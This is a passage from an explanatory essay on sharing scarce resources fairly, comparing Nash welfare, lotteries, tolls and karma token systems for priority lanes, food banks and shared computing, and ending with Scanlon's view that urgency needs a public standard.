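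Over many days, the rule can save the often-late users' places for their urgent mornings without reducing anyone else's gain. Suppose the fifty steady users get *x* of the 20 places. Each gains 2 × *x* ÷ 50 = 0.04*x* a day. The often-late users get the other 20 − *x* places, and each gains 3 × (20 − *x*) ÷ 50 = 0.06 × (20 − *x*). The groups are equally large, so the product of all hundred gains is largest when *x* × (20 − *x*) is largest, which is at *x* = 10. The users' urgency numbers affect only the factors 0.04 and 0.06, which don't change the answer.

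Each group therefore gets ten places, so every user gets a place on 20 per cent of days, which is the fair share. Steady users gain 0.4 a day, as they did under the lottery. Often-late users gain ½ × 3 × 0.4 = 0.6 a day, because they have a 40 per cent chance of a place on urgent mornings and none on easy ones.

| Places per 100 users | Days with a place under Nash welfare, steady user | Days with a place under Nash welfare, often-late user | Average gain, lottery | Average gain, Nash welfare | Average gain, most urgent first |
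|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 30% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60 | 70% | 50% | 1.2 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

With 50 or more places, maximising the product and maximising the sum give the same allocation. With 60 places, the often-late users get a place on every urgent morning, and the steady users take the remaining 35. In this example, Nash welfare departs from the utilitarian result only when capacity is smaller than the share of days on which the often-late users are urgent, which is also when serving the most urgent first leaves steady users with less than their fair share.

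### Equal budgets

The result is easier to understand if we imagine that each user has a notional budget of 1 a day to spend on places. Elokda and colleagues show that the best allocation behaves as if every place had a price, known as a *shadow price* because nobody pays it, and as if no user could spend more than their priority weight in the long run. With 20 places, the hundred budgets give a price of 100 ÷ 20 = 5, so each user can afford a place on one day in five. With 60 places, the price is 50 ÷ 35, or about 1.43. Steady users spend their whole budget and get a place on 70 per cent of days. Often-late users get a place on every urgent morning, which takes about 0.71 of their daily budget on average. They leave the rest unspent because an easy morning is not worth the price. A karma system gives users real budgets of this kind.

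Equal budgets favour people who are rarely in a hurry. Elokda and colleagues think this is right, since such people ask for priority less often and their urgent days stand out more from their other days. Suppose fifty drivers have urgency 3 on half of all days, fifty others have it on one day in ten, and everyone has urgency 1 otherwise. On an average morning, 30 drivers at urgency 3 compete for 20 places. Serving the most urgent first gives each of the 30 a two-in-three chance. Under Nash welfare, the rarely urgent drivers get a place on every urgent morning, and the others get one on 60 per cent of theirs.

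Elokda and colleagues prove some other properties for cases in which each user wants at least one of the resources and more people want each resource than it can serve:

- Everyone gains over the benchmark. A single gain of 0 makes the whole product 0, so any plan that gives everyone something beats a plan that leaves someone out. With 20 places, serving the most urgent first scores 0 because the steady users get nothing.
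- Two people who differ only in scale get gains in the same ratio as their scales. The user who reports 30 and 10 gets a place exactly as often as one who reports 3 and 1, and by their own numbers gains ten times as much.
- Nobody gets a particular place on a less urgent day unless they are certain of it on all their more urgent days.
- No contested place stays empty.

The first property guarantees only an improvement on the benchmark, so a person can still get less than the lottery would give. In the earlier case with 80 steady users and 85 places, Nash welfare gives the same result as serving the most urgent first, so the often-late users again do worse than under the lottery. Elokda and colleagues expect people who get less than their fair share in this way to overstate how often they are urgent.

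Another argument for the product starts from what each person should be guaranteed. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) considers people dividing whole items, such as the contents of a house. A division is *proportional* if each person gets at least an equal share of the total value by their own valuation, and *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's items. Whole items can seldom be divided to meet either standard exactly, so the paper lets a division fall short by a limited number of items. Among rules that depend only on people's gains, maximising the product is the only one that can guarantee either standard within such a limit for any number of people. Maximising the sum fails even when all the items are identical, since it gives everything to whoever puts the highest number on them.

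The lane example with 20 places meets both standards. A steady user would value an often-late user's places at 0.4 a day, the same as their own. An often-late user would value a steady user's places at 0.4, less than the 0.6 they get from their own. But the guarantee fails with 85 places, because nobody can use two places in the lane on the same morning. The argument therefore suits scarce places better than plentiful ones.

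### What it costs not to compare

With 20 places, the average gain is 0.5 under Nash welfare and 0.6 when the most urgent go first. If people's numbers are comparable, the total gain is therefore one sixth lower under Nash welfare. The difference falls to about an eighth at 30 places, a twentieth at 40, and zero at 50.

Someone who thinks the numbers are not comparable has no reason to accept the figure of one sixth, because it depends on how each group's numbers are scaled. If we double the steady users' numbers, the largest possible total is 80, from giving them every place. Nash welfare still splits the places equally and yields 70, so the loss is an eighth. If we halve their numbers instead, Nash welfare again splits the places equally, but the loss is a third.

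Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, show that this problem affects how planners judge tolls. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio between the best outcome a planner could arrange and the worst that can result when all travellers choose their own routes, so a ratio of 1 means that the travellers' choices do as well as the planner's. In a small network with two travellers, a toll of 4 worsened the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 when the researchers added up the travellers' gains, improved it from 1.134 to 1.057 when they multiplied the gains, and left it at 1.143 when they looked only at the worse-off traveller.

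They then simulated 14,178 trips through Zurich by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs a kilometre made the traffic much more efficient as measured by the sum, but not by the other two measures. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) adds an example in which rescaling one player's numbers changes the ratio based on the sum but not the ratio based on the product. A stable ratio is useful to a planner who can't justify a common scale, but it doesn't make the product the right measure.

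### Trading departure times

In the simulated rush hour of 9,000 commuters, people can trade time intervals as well as days, because a priority place saves the most in the ninth 15-minute interval and less at other times.

Elokda and colleagues first maximised the product separately for each day. This gave every commuter the same chance of every interval, however urgent the trip. All four groups were better off than with no control, but maximising the long-run product improved on this considerably. Commuters with urgency 9 on one day in eight gave up most of their share of most intervals in return for more places in the eighth and ninth. The steady group gave up some places in the seventh, eighth and ninth intervals and got more in all the others.

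Elokda and colleagues describe these trades as mutually beneficial, but by their numbers the steady group only breaks even. The priority places save 7,200 units a day in total, or 0.8 per commuter. Under the best plan, the shadow price of an interval is proportional to what it saves, so equal budgets give everyone the same 0.8, which they use on their own most urgent days. A commuter with urgency 9 gains 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 a day, compared with 1.6 under a daily lottery. A steady commuter gains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, the same as under the lottery.

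This is still far better for the steady group than the utilitarian rule. But all of the gain over the lottery goes to people whose urgency varies, as in the example with a hundred users. A steady commuter values a place equally every day, and so gains nothing from moving it to another day. The steady users might reply that the others' gain depends on an arrangement that everyone has to accept, and that steady users should therefore get some of the benefit.

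### Lanes and parking together

Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2024), in *To Travel Quickly or to Park Conveniently*, used Nash welfare to judge rules for sharing two resources. Half of the simulated users lived in the suburbs and needed both the motorway and a parking space every day. The other half lived in the city and needed parking every day but the motorway on only half the days. Anyone who needed a resource had urgency 9 on a quarter of days and 1 on the rest. Users bid karma tokens for priority lanes and priority parking, and the researchers compared eight ways of sharing out the tokens and exchanging them between the two resources. They chose Nash welfare because the study had no common measure, such as money, for comparing the two kinds of user.

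The benchmark was congestion with no priority places, which gave suburban users an average payoff of 3.75 and city users 2.625. Every design improved on both figures, by 18 to 23 per cent for suburban users and 24 to 31 per cent for city users, but the designs split the gains differently. When one token was worth the same for lanes and parking, sharing the tokens only among people who used a resource that day raised suburban users' payoff by 0.815 and city users' by 0.650. Sharing them among everyone raised the payoffs by 0.752 and 0.819. The product of the two gains is about 0.53 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, the highest of the eight designs, so Elokda and colleagues preferred to share with everyone.

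The sum would have picked the same design, since the gains total 1.47 in one case and 1.57 in the other. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on refusing to compare suburban and city users. Refusing to compare them does help with the choice of how to average payoffs. City users' payoff from the motorway is 0 on days when they don't need it, and an analyst can count those zeros in the average or leave them out. When everyone shares the tokens, leaving them out multiplies city users' average gain by four thirds under every design. A sum would then give city users a third more influence just because of the averaging method, but the product ranks the designs in the same order with or without the zeros.

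### The choice of benchmark

Nash welfare measures each person's gain from a benchmark, so whoever chooses the benchmark influences the result. Shilov, He and colleagues list several candidates, including the status quo, a minimum level of service, and the option of not travelling. These can give quite different results.

Suppose the steady users insist on the lottery as the benchmark because they think they are owed at least an equal share. The rule then multiplies gains above 0.4 instead of above 0. The best plan gives the steady users about 11.7 places instead of 10. They gain 0.47 a day and the often-late users gain 0.5, so both groups do better than the 0.4 the lottery gives them. If some plan is better than the lottery for everyone, this benchmark ensures that nobody ends up worse off than under the lottery.

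A benchmark can also preserve an old advantage. For example, a past decision might have given the often-late users permits for ten of the 20 places, which they use at random, while the other ten stand empty. With that benchmark, the often-late users start from 0.4 and the steady users from 0. The best plan gives the steady users only 6.7 places. They gain 0.27 a day, and the often-late users gain 0.8. The allocation would be the same if everyone started from no service and each often-late user had a priority weight of 2, so the old permits act as a hidden weight that nobody has had to justify.

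Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that some marginalised drivers have longer delays in the benchmark because they live farther away, and they leave open whether a rule should make up for this, perhaps with larger weights. They reply that anyone who calls a benchmark inequitable is already comparing people. This is true, but it doesn't make the benchmark neutral. A planner who can't compare permit holders with other drivers has no grounds for calling the permits either fair or unfair. In practice, a benchmark in which no one is served is easier to defend than the status quo, because it treats everyone alike and doesn't depend on who won past disputes.

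### People whose need is always greater

Suppose a painful illness makes every hour in traffic three times as bad for a steady user, raising their daily urgency from 2 to 6. Under Nash welfare they still get a place on one day in five, like everyone else, because multiplying all of a user's urgencies by the same number doesn't change the allocation. This protects steady users from other people's inflated numbers, but it also means they don't get more places when their own urgency really is higher.

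Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, work through a similar case with two electric cars that share a limited supply of power. Many splits are stable, meaning that neither driver would change their own charging while the other's stays the same. Engineers often pick the split that charges both drivers the same price for the shared limit. If the cars are alike, each gets half. If the first car's costs are tripled to represent a more critical need, the equal-price split gives it about 66 per cent, while the split that Nash welfare selects doesn't change. Hall and colleagues say that whether the first car should get more depends on whether the factor of 3 has been accurately measured or reported.

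The usual remedy is a priority weight. If the ill driver has a weight of 3 and everyone else has a weight of 1, the ill driver has three times the notional budget and gets a place on three days in five. Weights are easy to justify where rights already exist, as with the farmers' water rights that Shilov and colleagues used as exponents. Otherwise, someone has to decide that illness deserves three times as many places as ordinary commuting, which is a comparison between people. Giving everyone a weight of 1 is also a decision, though easier to overlook.

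Elokda and colleagues can answer that a weight compares claims to service, not private feelings, and that people can argue about it in public. A road authority could base the weight on a doctor's certificate or some other public standard without asking how much each person suffers. This is a good reply, but it narrows the view, because Nash welfare then determines how people should use their shares over time but not how large the shares should be. A further problem is that someone might deserve extra priority on the road but not in charging a car, and Elokda and colleagues know of no formal version of Nash welfare that gives one person different weights for different resources.

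### Does a road resemble a bargain?

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of people's gains as a solution to bargaining. Two people can both gain if they agree, and if they don't, they fall back on some default. When the gains are in money, maximising the product splits the surplus over the default equally. Economists such as Ariel Rubinstein later showed that two self-interested people who take turns making offers can reach the same result. Elokda and colleagues suggest that society bargains over traffic rules in a similar way, and that New York's 73 years of argument over congestion pricing might have ended sooner if the city had aimed for the largest Nash welfare.

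The comparison with bargaining is strained. Nash's theory describes people who can each refuse a deal, but a single commuter can't stop a road authority from opening a priority lane. People with a comfortable fallback also do better in a bargain because they have less to lose by refusing, which is a poor reason to give them more of a public road. The drivers with old permits do well under Nash welfare because they have such a fallback.

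Peitler objects to using Nash's solution even where a neutral arbitrator decides. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible item, Nash's solution ranks tossing a coin above giving the item to either person. As in Harsanyi's theorem, an arbitrator who is consistent about risk can't rank the toss above both outcomes. Peitler accepts that a coin may be useful to break a tie or restrain a biased arbitrator, and that people may value a public toss as a sign of equal treatment. He asks us to set these reasons aside by imagining a secret toss, and doubts that anyone would still insist on it. He notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases.

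The objection has less force for a lane that people use every day. The controller doesn't have to rely on one toss, because the places can be shared out over the year so that each steady user gets about one day in five. But someone who simply adds up gains will still object. If the two groups' gains are equally important, taking 10 places from urgent drivers and giving them to steady ones loses 10 units every day, however evenly the controller spreads the places. The defender of Nash welfare has to answer either that the loss of 10 units means nothing without a common scale, or that people with equal rights to a road are owed a share of it even when someone else could make better use of their place. Finding a reliable scale would defeat only the first answer.

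## Tokens that buy only the resource

Under Nash welfare, the best plan treats each user as if they had an equal budget to spend on places, but a controller has to know everyone's urgency to work out the spending. A road authority could instead give drivers real budgets, in tokens that buy only places, and let them decide when to spend them. A driver who spends a token on an easy morning has one fewer for an urgent one. Each driver therefore weighs today against their own future days, so nobody has to compare urgency between drivers.

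### One token for two days

In their 2025 article, Elokda and colleagues begin with a lane that opens for only two days and has room for half the users. Each day, every user is equally likely to have high or low urgency. Each user gets one token, good for one entry on either day. If too many people offer their tokens, the controller draws lots, and only those who get in lose their token.

Urgency is either high (*H*) or low (*L*). A user with urgency *H* on the first day should offer the token. At most, keeping it could secure a guaranteed place on the second day, worth (*H* + *L*) ÷ 2 on average. That is less than *H*, and a user whose offer fails loses nothing.

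A user with urgency *L* on the first day can use the token now and gain *L*, or wait. Waiting gains the least if everyone else waits too. All the users then offer their tokens on the second day, each has an even chance of a place, and the expected gain is (*H* + *L*) ÷ 4. This is more than *L* whenever *H* is more than three times *L*. Offering the token on the first day only if the day is urgent is then a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. If *H* is smaller, this honest strategy is still best as long as the others are honest, because about half the users then spend their tokens on the first day and anyone who waits is sure of a place on the second.

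For a single day without payments, Hylland's theorem leaves little besides a lottery. Adding a second day removes some of the waste. Suppose every user is often-late, with urgency 3 or 1. An honest user then gains 2.5 on average over the two days, compared with 2 from a lottery and 3 from a controller who knew everyone's urgency. The tokens fall half a unit short of the controller because, on the second day, people with tokens get in even if they are in no hurry, while people who are urgent two days in a row do not.

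### Rationing urgent days

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that this waste almost disappears over many days if the controller rations reports. A user who is urgent half the time must report urgency on exactly 20 days out of 40, and each day the controller applies a fixed rule to the reports. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that this works for any rule that can't be changed to make one person better off on average without making someone else worse off. If all users report as honestly as the ration allows, the outcome gets arbitrarily close to the best possible one as the number of days grows.

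The reason is that luck evens out over time. Over two days, a user's actual number of urgent days differs from the ration of one by half a day on average, so one report in four is false. The average gap is about 2.5 days (6 per cent) over 40 days and about 8 days (2 per cent) over 400 days. In a laboratory test published by Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm in 2012, people who had 20 tokens for 40 rounds came close to the best possible result.

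But the controller has to know in advance how often each person is urgent, because the size of the ration depends on it. The number of days must also be finite, since an endless series would need an endless supply of tokens. And the scheme doesn't settle which rule to apply to the reports. If the controller serves the most urgent first, the often-late users will report a 3 on half of all days, and with 20 places the steady users will still never get in, even though everyone is reporting truthfully.

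### Karma, round by round

Karma needs neither an end date nor any knowledge of people's patterns. Suppose each of the hundred users starts with 10 tokens. Every morning, users who want one of the 20 places bid some of their tokens, and the 20 highest bidders get in. In the 2025 version, each winner pays the lowest winning bid, known as the *clearing price*. If that is 5 tokens, the system collects 100 and shares them equally at the end of the day, so each user gets one. A winner goes from 10 tokens to 6, and everyone else goes from 10 to 11. The total stays at 1,000, so the process can repeat every day indefinitely. Users with special rights, such as emergency caregivers, get a larger share of each day's payments.

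This determines how often each person gets in. With a steady price *p*, 20 places and 100 users, each user receives *p* × 20 ÷ 100 tokens a day and pays *p* for a place. Someone who spends all their tokens can therefore buy a place one day in five (20 ÷ 100), which is the fair share. The price cancels out, so doubling everyone's tokens would only double the price.

Users decide only which days to spend on, and nobody has to tell the system who is urgent or what a 3 means. If the often-late users save their tokens for urgent mornings, both groups gain what they would under the plan that maximises Nash welfare, 0.4 a day for steady users and 0.6 for the others.

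The match can fail because some users may not need all of their notional budget under the plan with the largest Nash welfare (the Nash plan). Elokda and colleagues call a problem *Nash-balanced* if everyone leaves the same fraction of their notional budget unspent. They prove that the Nash plan is then an equilibrium under karma, meaning that no user could do better by spending their tokens differently. With only one resource, a problem is Nash-balanced exactly when the Nash plan gives everyone the fair share.

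It does so in the running example with up to 50 places, because places are then so scarce that the often-late users use them only on urgent mornings. The simulated rush hour of 9,000 commuters is also Nash-balanced. With 60 places, the condition fails. The Nash plan would give the often-late users a place on 50 per cent of days and the steady users one on 70 per cent. Under karma, the often-late users have tokens left after covering every urgent morning and nothing else to buy, so they spend them on easy mornings until both groups get in on 60 per cent of days. The often-late users gain 1.6 instead of the 1.5 they would gain under the Nash plan, and the steady users gain 1.2 instead of 1.4.

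The condition can also fail when places are scarce. In the earlier case, there are 20 places, fifty drivers have urgency 3 on half of all days, fifty others have it on one day in ten, and everyone has urgency 1 otherwise. The Nash plan gives out places only for urgent mornings, and the hundred drivers together gain 60 units a day. Under karma, the rarely urgent drivers, like the others, get in on one day in five, so they use half of their places on mornings when they are in no hurry. The total falls to 50. Both groups still do better than under a lottery, but a sixth of the possible gain is lost because the rarely urgent drivers have more tokens than they need for their urgent days.

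The theorem also doesn't show that real bidders will find the equilibrium. It treats budgets as long-run averages, but a real user may run out of tokens after several bad mornings in a row.

### Tokens compared with a toll

A toll with an equal rebate works much like karma, except that the money can also be spent elsewhere. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit to everyone. With 20 places, a steady user's share is a fifth of a place a day, and selling it at $3 a place gains them 0.6 units. Under karma, they can spend the proceeds only on another place, which is worth 2 units to them, so they gain 0.4.

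| Places per 100 users | Steady user, karma | Often-late user, karma | Steady user, toll with equal rebate | Often-late user, toll with equal rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The toll is at least as good as karma for both groups in every row, so anyone who accepts dollars as a common scale and trusts the authority to return the money has little reason to choose karma. The steady users never gain more from karma than from a lottery.

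Each of those conditions is open to doubt. Drivers on Interstate 405, for example, get no equal rebate, whereas an operator would have no reason to keep karma, since the tokens buy nothing outside the lane. The common scale fails in the earlier case where the often-late users are poor, because a dollar is worth three times as much to them. The steady users outbid them for every place at $2. Each often-late user gets a rebate of 40 cents a day, worth 1.2 units to them and twice what karma would bring, but never gets into the lane, however late they are. Many economists would call this a good bargain, since the poor user prefers the cash. Someone who thinks of the lane as a public service that everybody should share in would disagree, and karma suits that view.

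### Four hundred people and fifty rounds

The 2024 experiment by Elokda and colleagues tested whether untrained people can use karma. They recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in 20 groups of 20. Each group played five practice rounds and then 50 rounds that counted. In each round, the computer paired people at random to compete for one place. Each person saw their own urgency and token balance but not the other's, and had ten seconds to bid. The higher bidder got the place, added their urgency for that round to their score, and gave up the tokens they had bid. The system then divided all the tokens collected equally among the 20 people in the group. People started with 9 tokens and could hold at most 18. Active players earned $9.61 on average, depending on their scores.

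In half the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, it was 1 with probability 3/4 and 9 with probability 1/4. Half the groups under each urgency process could bid any whole number of tokens, while the rest could bid either nothing or half their balance. Everyone in a group had the same urgency process, so the experiment did not test how karma works between steady and often-late users.

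The researchers compared each score with what random allocation would have given on average for the same urgencies. Nineteen of the 20 groups did better, and one fell 0.87 per cent short. The median group gained 5.2 per cent where urgency was 1 or 5, and 9.1 per cent where it was 1 or 9. With ten groups of each kind, this difference is only weakly significant. Free bidding and two-option bidding gave nearly the same results, with median gains of 6.9 and 6.5 per cent.

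These gains are small compared with what was possible. With urgency 1 or 5, at least one person in a pair is urgent three times in four, so always serving the more urgent one yields ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 1 = 4 units per pair, a third more than the 3 units from random allocation. With urgency 1 or 9, the same calculation gives 7 units, 40% more than the 5 from random allocation. In both cases, the median group got less than a fifth of the available gain, whereas the theoretical equilibrium gets nearly all of it. Elokda and colleagues also simulated rations of the Jackson and Sonnenschein kind, giving players 12 tokens when 25 would have been right, and 25 when 12 would have been right. These rations still captured about half the available gain, but the simulated players followed their instructions perfectly, unlike the people on Mechanical Turk.

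The finding that karma was better than random allocation for 90 per cent of participants comes from comparing groups. The researchers ranked people by how much they gained, divided them into tenths, and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation, where some people are also luckier than others. Nine of the ten groups did better under karma. Eight did better than under a system of strict turns, which spreads luck more evenly. But the median person in the third-lowest tenth under karma still scored 2.4 per cent less than random allocation would have given them on average, so roughly a quarter of participants probably did worse than that average. In the lowest tenth, the median loss was 52 per cent, compared with 32 per cent under random allocation.

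Much of that lowest tenth consisted of people who had stopped playing. The computer bid zero for these 23 people in every round. Without them, even the lowest tenth did better than under random allocation in most versions of the game. That is reassuring about people who try, but some users of a real road would forget to bid, and they would lose out.

The most common mistake was bidding too much at low urgency. The median bid was 3 tokens at low urgency and 4 at high urgency, and the worst performers bid almost the same at both levels. People whose bids were within about one token of the theoretical best still gained nearly as much as the theory predicts, and those who were two tokens off gained about half as much. Training also helped. In an extra session, 28 graduate students from a course in applied game theory had a median gain of 36.7 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent for the online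 participants in the same version.

### Food banks bidding with shares

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to some 200 regional food banks across the United States, ran the largest test of such a system outside a laboratory. Until 2005 it used a queue, in which a food bank's position depended on how much food it had received relative to the number of poor people in its area (Prendergast, 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*). The queue worked very well by its own standard, since a food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food by weight.

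A pound of food was worth more to some food banks than to others. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what food banks received and knew little about the rest. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank had four to six hours to accept a load, and a refused load still counted against its position in the queue.

Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design a replacement with a group that included eight food bank directors. One of them, John Arnold, objected at the start: "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The group chose tokens called shares instead of real money, because food banks in rich areas would have raised more money. Each food bank receives shares in proportion to need. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the winners give up the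 shares they bid. At midnight the system redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to need. Elokda and colleagues describe this as effectively a karma system.

Most of the other rules protect small food banks. They can bid jointly for part of a truckload, borrow shares without interest, or ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them. Bids can go as low as minus 2,000 shares, so food banks can receive shares for taking food that nobody wants. The supply of shares grows with the total supply of food, so past prices remain a useful guide.

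| | Under the queue | Under the share system |
|---|---|---|
| What a food bank receives | similar food for all, in pounds proportional to need | whatever it chooses to bid for, with a budget proportional to need |
| Estimated value of the food | baseline | 21 per cent higher, or $115 million a year |
| Transport | baseline | $16 million a year saved by collecting food closer to home |
| Donations | baseline | more than 100 million pounds higher |

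The figures come from Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022). He also found that small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. So equal budgets per client did not lead to equal amounts of food per client, and fears that a market would favour large food banks proved wrong.

The size of the benefit depends on the model economists use to value the food. Altmann inferred food banks' needs from their bids, and estimates that welfare is 32.7 per cent higher than under the old queue and that 87.9 per cent of food banks are better off. An earlier version of the study put the gain at 17.1 per cent. Every version finds a substantial improvement, but none can be used to compare the gain to a family in Idaho with the gain to one in Los Angeles. Feeding America makes that comparison before the bidding starts, based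 on the number of poor people in each area.

In this system, tokens also ration the most desirable goods. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) follows Daryle Bascom, who bids for a food bank in Missouri. One morning he won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares. A load of baby formula went to a food bank in New York for 40,000, more than he had in his account.

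### Credits for shared computers

Teams that share computers have a similar problem, because each needs a lot of computing power in some weeks and little in others. A common rule divides the machines as evenly as possible each time among the teams that want them. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) shows how badly this can treat a patient team. Three teams each contribute one machine to a pool for three rounds. Two of the teams want two machines in every round, and the third wants none until the last round, when it wants six. The first two share the third team's machine for two rounds, and then all three get one machine each. In total, the first two teams get 4 units of computing each and the third gets 1.

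A credit system would record that the third team had lent two units after two rounds, so that team could claim all three machines in the last round, and each team would end with 3 units. Zahedi and Freeman propose a rule of this kind. They also prove that under any rule that treats teams alike regardless of their names, repays lenders in this way, and never leaves a machine idle while someone wants it, teams can sometimes gain by misreporting what they need.

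Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues proposed an earlier credit scheme, also called Karma, in 2023. It guarantees each team part of its machines and lends out the rest, first to the teams that have received the least so far. Unlike the karma for road lanes, it has no auction, and one credit always buys the same amount of computing.

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fixed price is a mistake because it ignores how much more a machine is worth to some teams, or at some times, than others. Suppose two teams share two chips for two rounds. One team needs them badly in the first round and hardly at all in the second, and the other team's needs are the reverse. Each honestly asks for both chips every time, so the scheme splits them evenly. Each team gets one chip in the round that matters to it, but could have had two if the teams had traded their shares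 across rounds.

Teams that act strategically can do no better. Suppose the first team values a chip at 0.4 in the first round and 1 in the second, while the other team wants chips only in the second round and values them at 1 each. If the scheme favours whoever has used less, the first team will ask for nothing in the first round to keep its claim to a chip in the second. Both chips sit idle in the first round, and each team gains 1. If prices could vary, a first-round chip would cost 0.4 times as much as a second-round chip. With equal budgets and both teams taking prices as given, the first team would buy both early chips and 0.6 of a late one, and the other would buy 1.4 late chips. Each would gain 1.4.

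The criticism applies to the 2023 scheme and to any other in which one token always buys one unit, but not to karma with bidding, where the price already varies. Even so, Sivan and colleagues prove that a team paying *f* times the average price can count on only 1/*f* of its fair share, so a team paying a quarter more than average is sure of only four fifths. On a road, this would affect people whose urgent mornings coincide with everyone else's, such as parents on the first day of term.

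Google has used a company-wide market of this kind to divide hundreds of thousands of AI training chips among its teams. Each team receives credits, and the price of each type of chip changes about once a minute. Under the market, 93 per cent of chips were busy, against 75 per cent in a pool of similar size where managers had assigned chips to teams in advance. This supports letting chips move between teams, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from prices, because there was no fixed-price credit scheme for comparison.

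Google does not aim for equal shares either. Its managers give more credits to teams whose work they consider more important to the company. In *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart*, Deng, Fikioris and colleagues (2026) stress that their market's fairness is not social equity, since the budgets express the company's priorities. They treat the credits as having no value outside the market. That is true for the teams, but Sivan and colleagues mention that business units pay for their buying power with real dollars that they could have spent on staff.

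### Effort and hoarding

Few commuters would want to bid in an auction in the morning. The experiment suggests that bidding can be simple, since a choice between nothing and half your balance worked about as well as free bidding, at least with two levels of urgency. Commuters could enter only whether today is urgent, and a phone could calculate the bid. In Google's market, engineers already rank their jobs by importance, and software turns the ranking into bids, usually with its default settings. Commuters would still have to judge whether today is more urgent than usual, and people in the experiment found it hard not to overbid when their urgency was low.

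Karma is meant to be saved, but too much saving causes trouble. A user who rarely travels could build up a huge balance, taking tokens out of circulation and lowering prices for everyone else until the saver came back and outbid them. Most systems therefore limit balances. In the experiment, people with 18 tokens received no more until they spent some. Feeding America also stops giving a food bank shares above a certain balance, reasoning that one with plenty of local donations doesn't need more, according to Conversable Economist's *How Food Banks Use Markets* (2017). Google limits a team's bids in relation to its income and requires the team to be able to pay its bid for two hours.

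A limit on saved tokens disadvantages people whose emergencies are rare and serious. Someone who needs the lane badly once a year would like to save for months to be certain of a place, but may reach the limit within a few weeks. After that, they earn no more tokens for the mornings they stay out of the lane.

### Joining separate token systems

The steady users gain so little from karma because they have nothing better to spend their tokens on. A second resource could change that. Suppose the hundred users also share charging points for electric cars, with 20 places a day, and the groups swap roles. The lane's steady users have urgency 3 or 1 for charging, and its often-late users always have urgency 2. Two lotteries would give each user 0.8 in all. With a separate token system for each resource, each user gains 0.4 from one and 0.6 from the other, or 1.0 in all. If the same tokens work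 for both resources, everyone spends them all on the resource where their urgency varies, gets a place there on 80 per cent of their urgent days, and gains 1.2.

Elokda and colleagues prove that, in theory, such a merger leaves nobody worse off. Each user's part of the returned tokens is still enough to buy the fair share of both resources at any prices, so users will choose something else only if they prefer it. The proof assumes that the merged system has an equilibrium. It may not have one if a few people want only a resource that hardly anyone else wants. They can have it every day for fewer tokens than they receive, so their balances grow without end, which is another reason to limit balances.

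Setting an exchange rate between two kinds of token achieves little, because people adjust their bids until the rate no longer matters. Similarly, each business unit in Google's market can create as many credits as it likes, but the company fixes the unit's total buying power, so creating more only makes each credit worth less.

If one token buys every resource, people may trade away something they will later need. Elokda and colleagues suggest that society may want to keep essential resources separate for this reason. They give the example of a single token for heating and transport, with which a poor household might accept a cold home in exchange for faster journeys. The damage to its health would not appear in anyone's urgency numbers. Tokens alone can't determine which resources are essential, since a household's bids show only what it is willing to give up.

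## The view that urgency needs a public standard

A household that would accept a cold home in exchange for faster journeys shows how much it wants the journeys, but not that other people owe it a fast journey as much as a warm home. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, made this distinction with the case of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man prefers the monument to the food, but Scanlon held that his claim to other people's help with the monument is weaker than his claim to their help with getting enough to eat.

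If that is right, urgency numbers, tolls and tokens measure the wrong thing, namely how strongly a person wants a place or what that person would give up for it. A controller who followed Scanlon would ask what the person wants the place for and whether other users can accept that reason.

### From preferences to reasons

The American philosopher Scanlon argues that nearly every theory of right and wrong compares what different people gain and lose, and so needs a standard for the comparison. He calls a standard *subjective* if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and *objective* otherwise.

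Subjective standards give the wrong answer about the monument. They also let some people impose on everyone else. In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, a review of Scanlon's essays, Darwall notes Scanlon's worry about people who have expensive tastes or attach "inordinate importance" to minor concerns. Under a subjective standard, a driver in the lane who finds a two-minute delay unbearable would go ahead of drivers with far more to lose.

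John Rawls had argued that people are responsible for their own tastes, presuming that they have some control over what they want. Scanlon thought this was the wrong explanation of the monument case, because how a person came by a taste seemed to him irrelevant to the strength of their claim on others. On his view, a man raised from birth to revere the god would have no stronger claim to help with the monument than a recent convert.

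Scanlon concluded that we do use an objective standard, but he called the reasons for doing so "inconclusive and possibly circular". If we call food more urgent than monuments only because we already think people have a stronger claim to food, then urgency can't explain why that claim is stronger.

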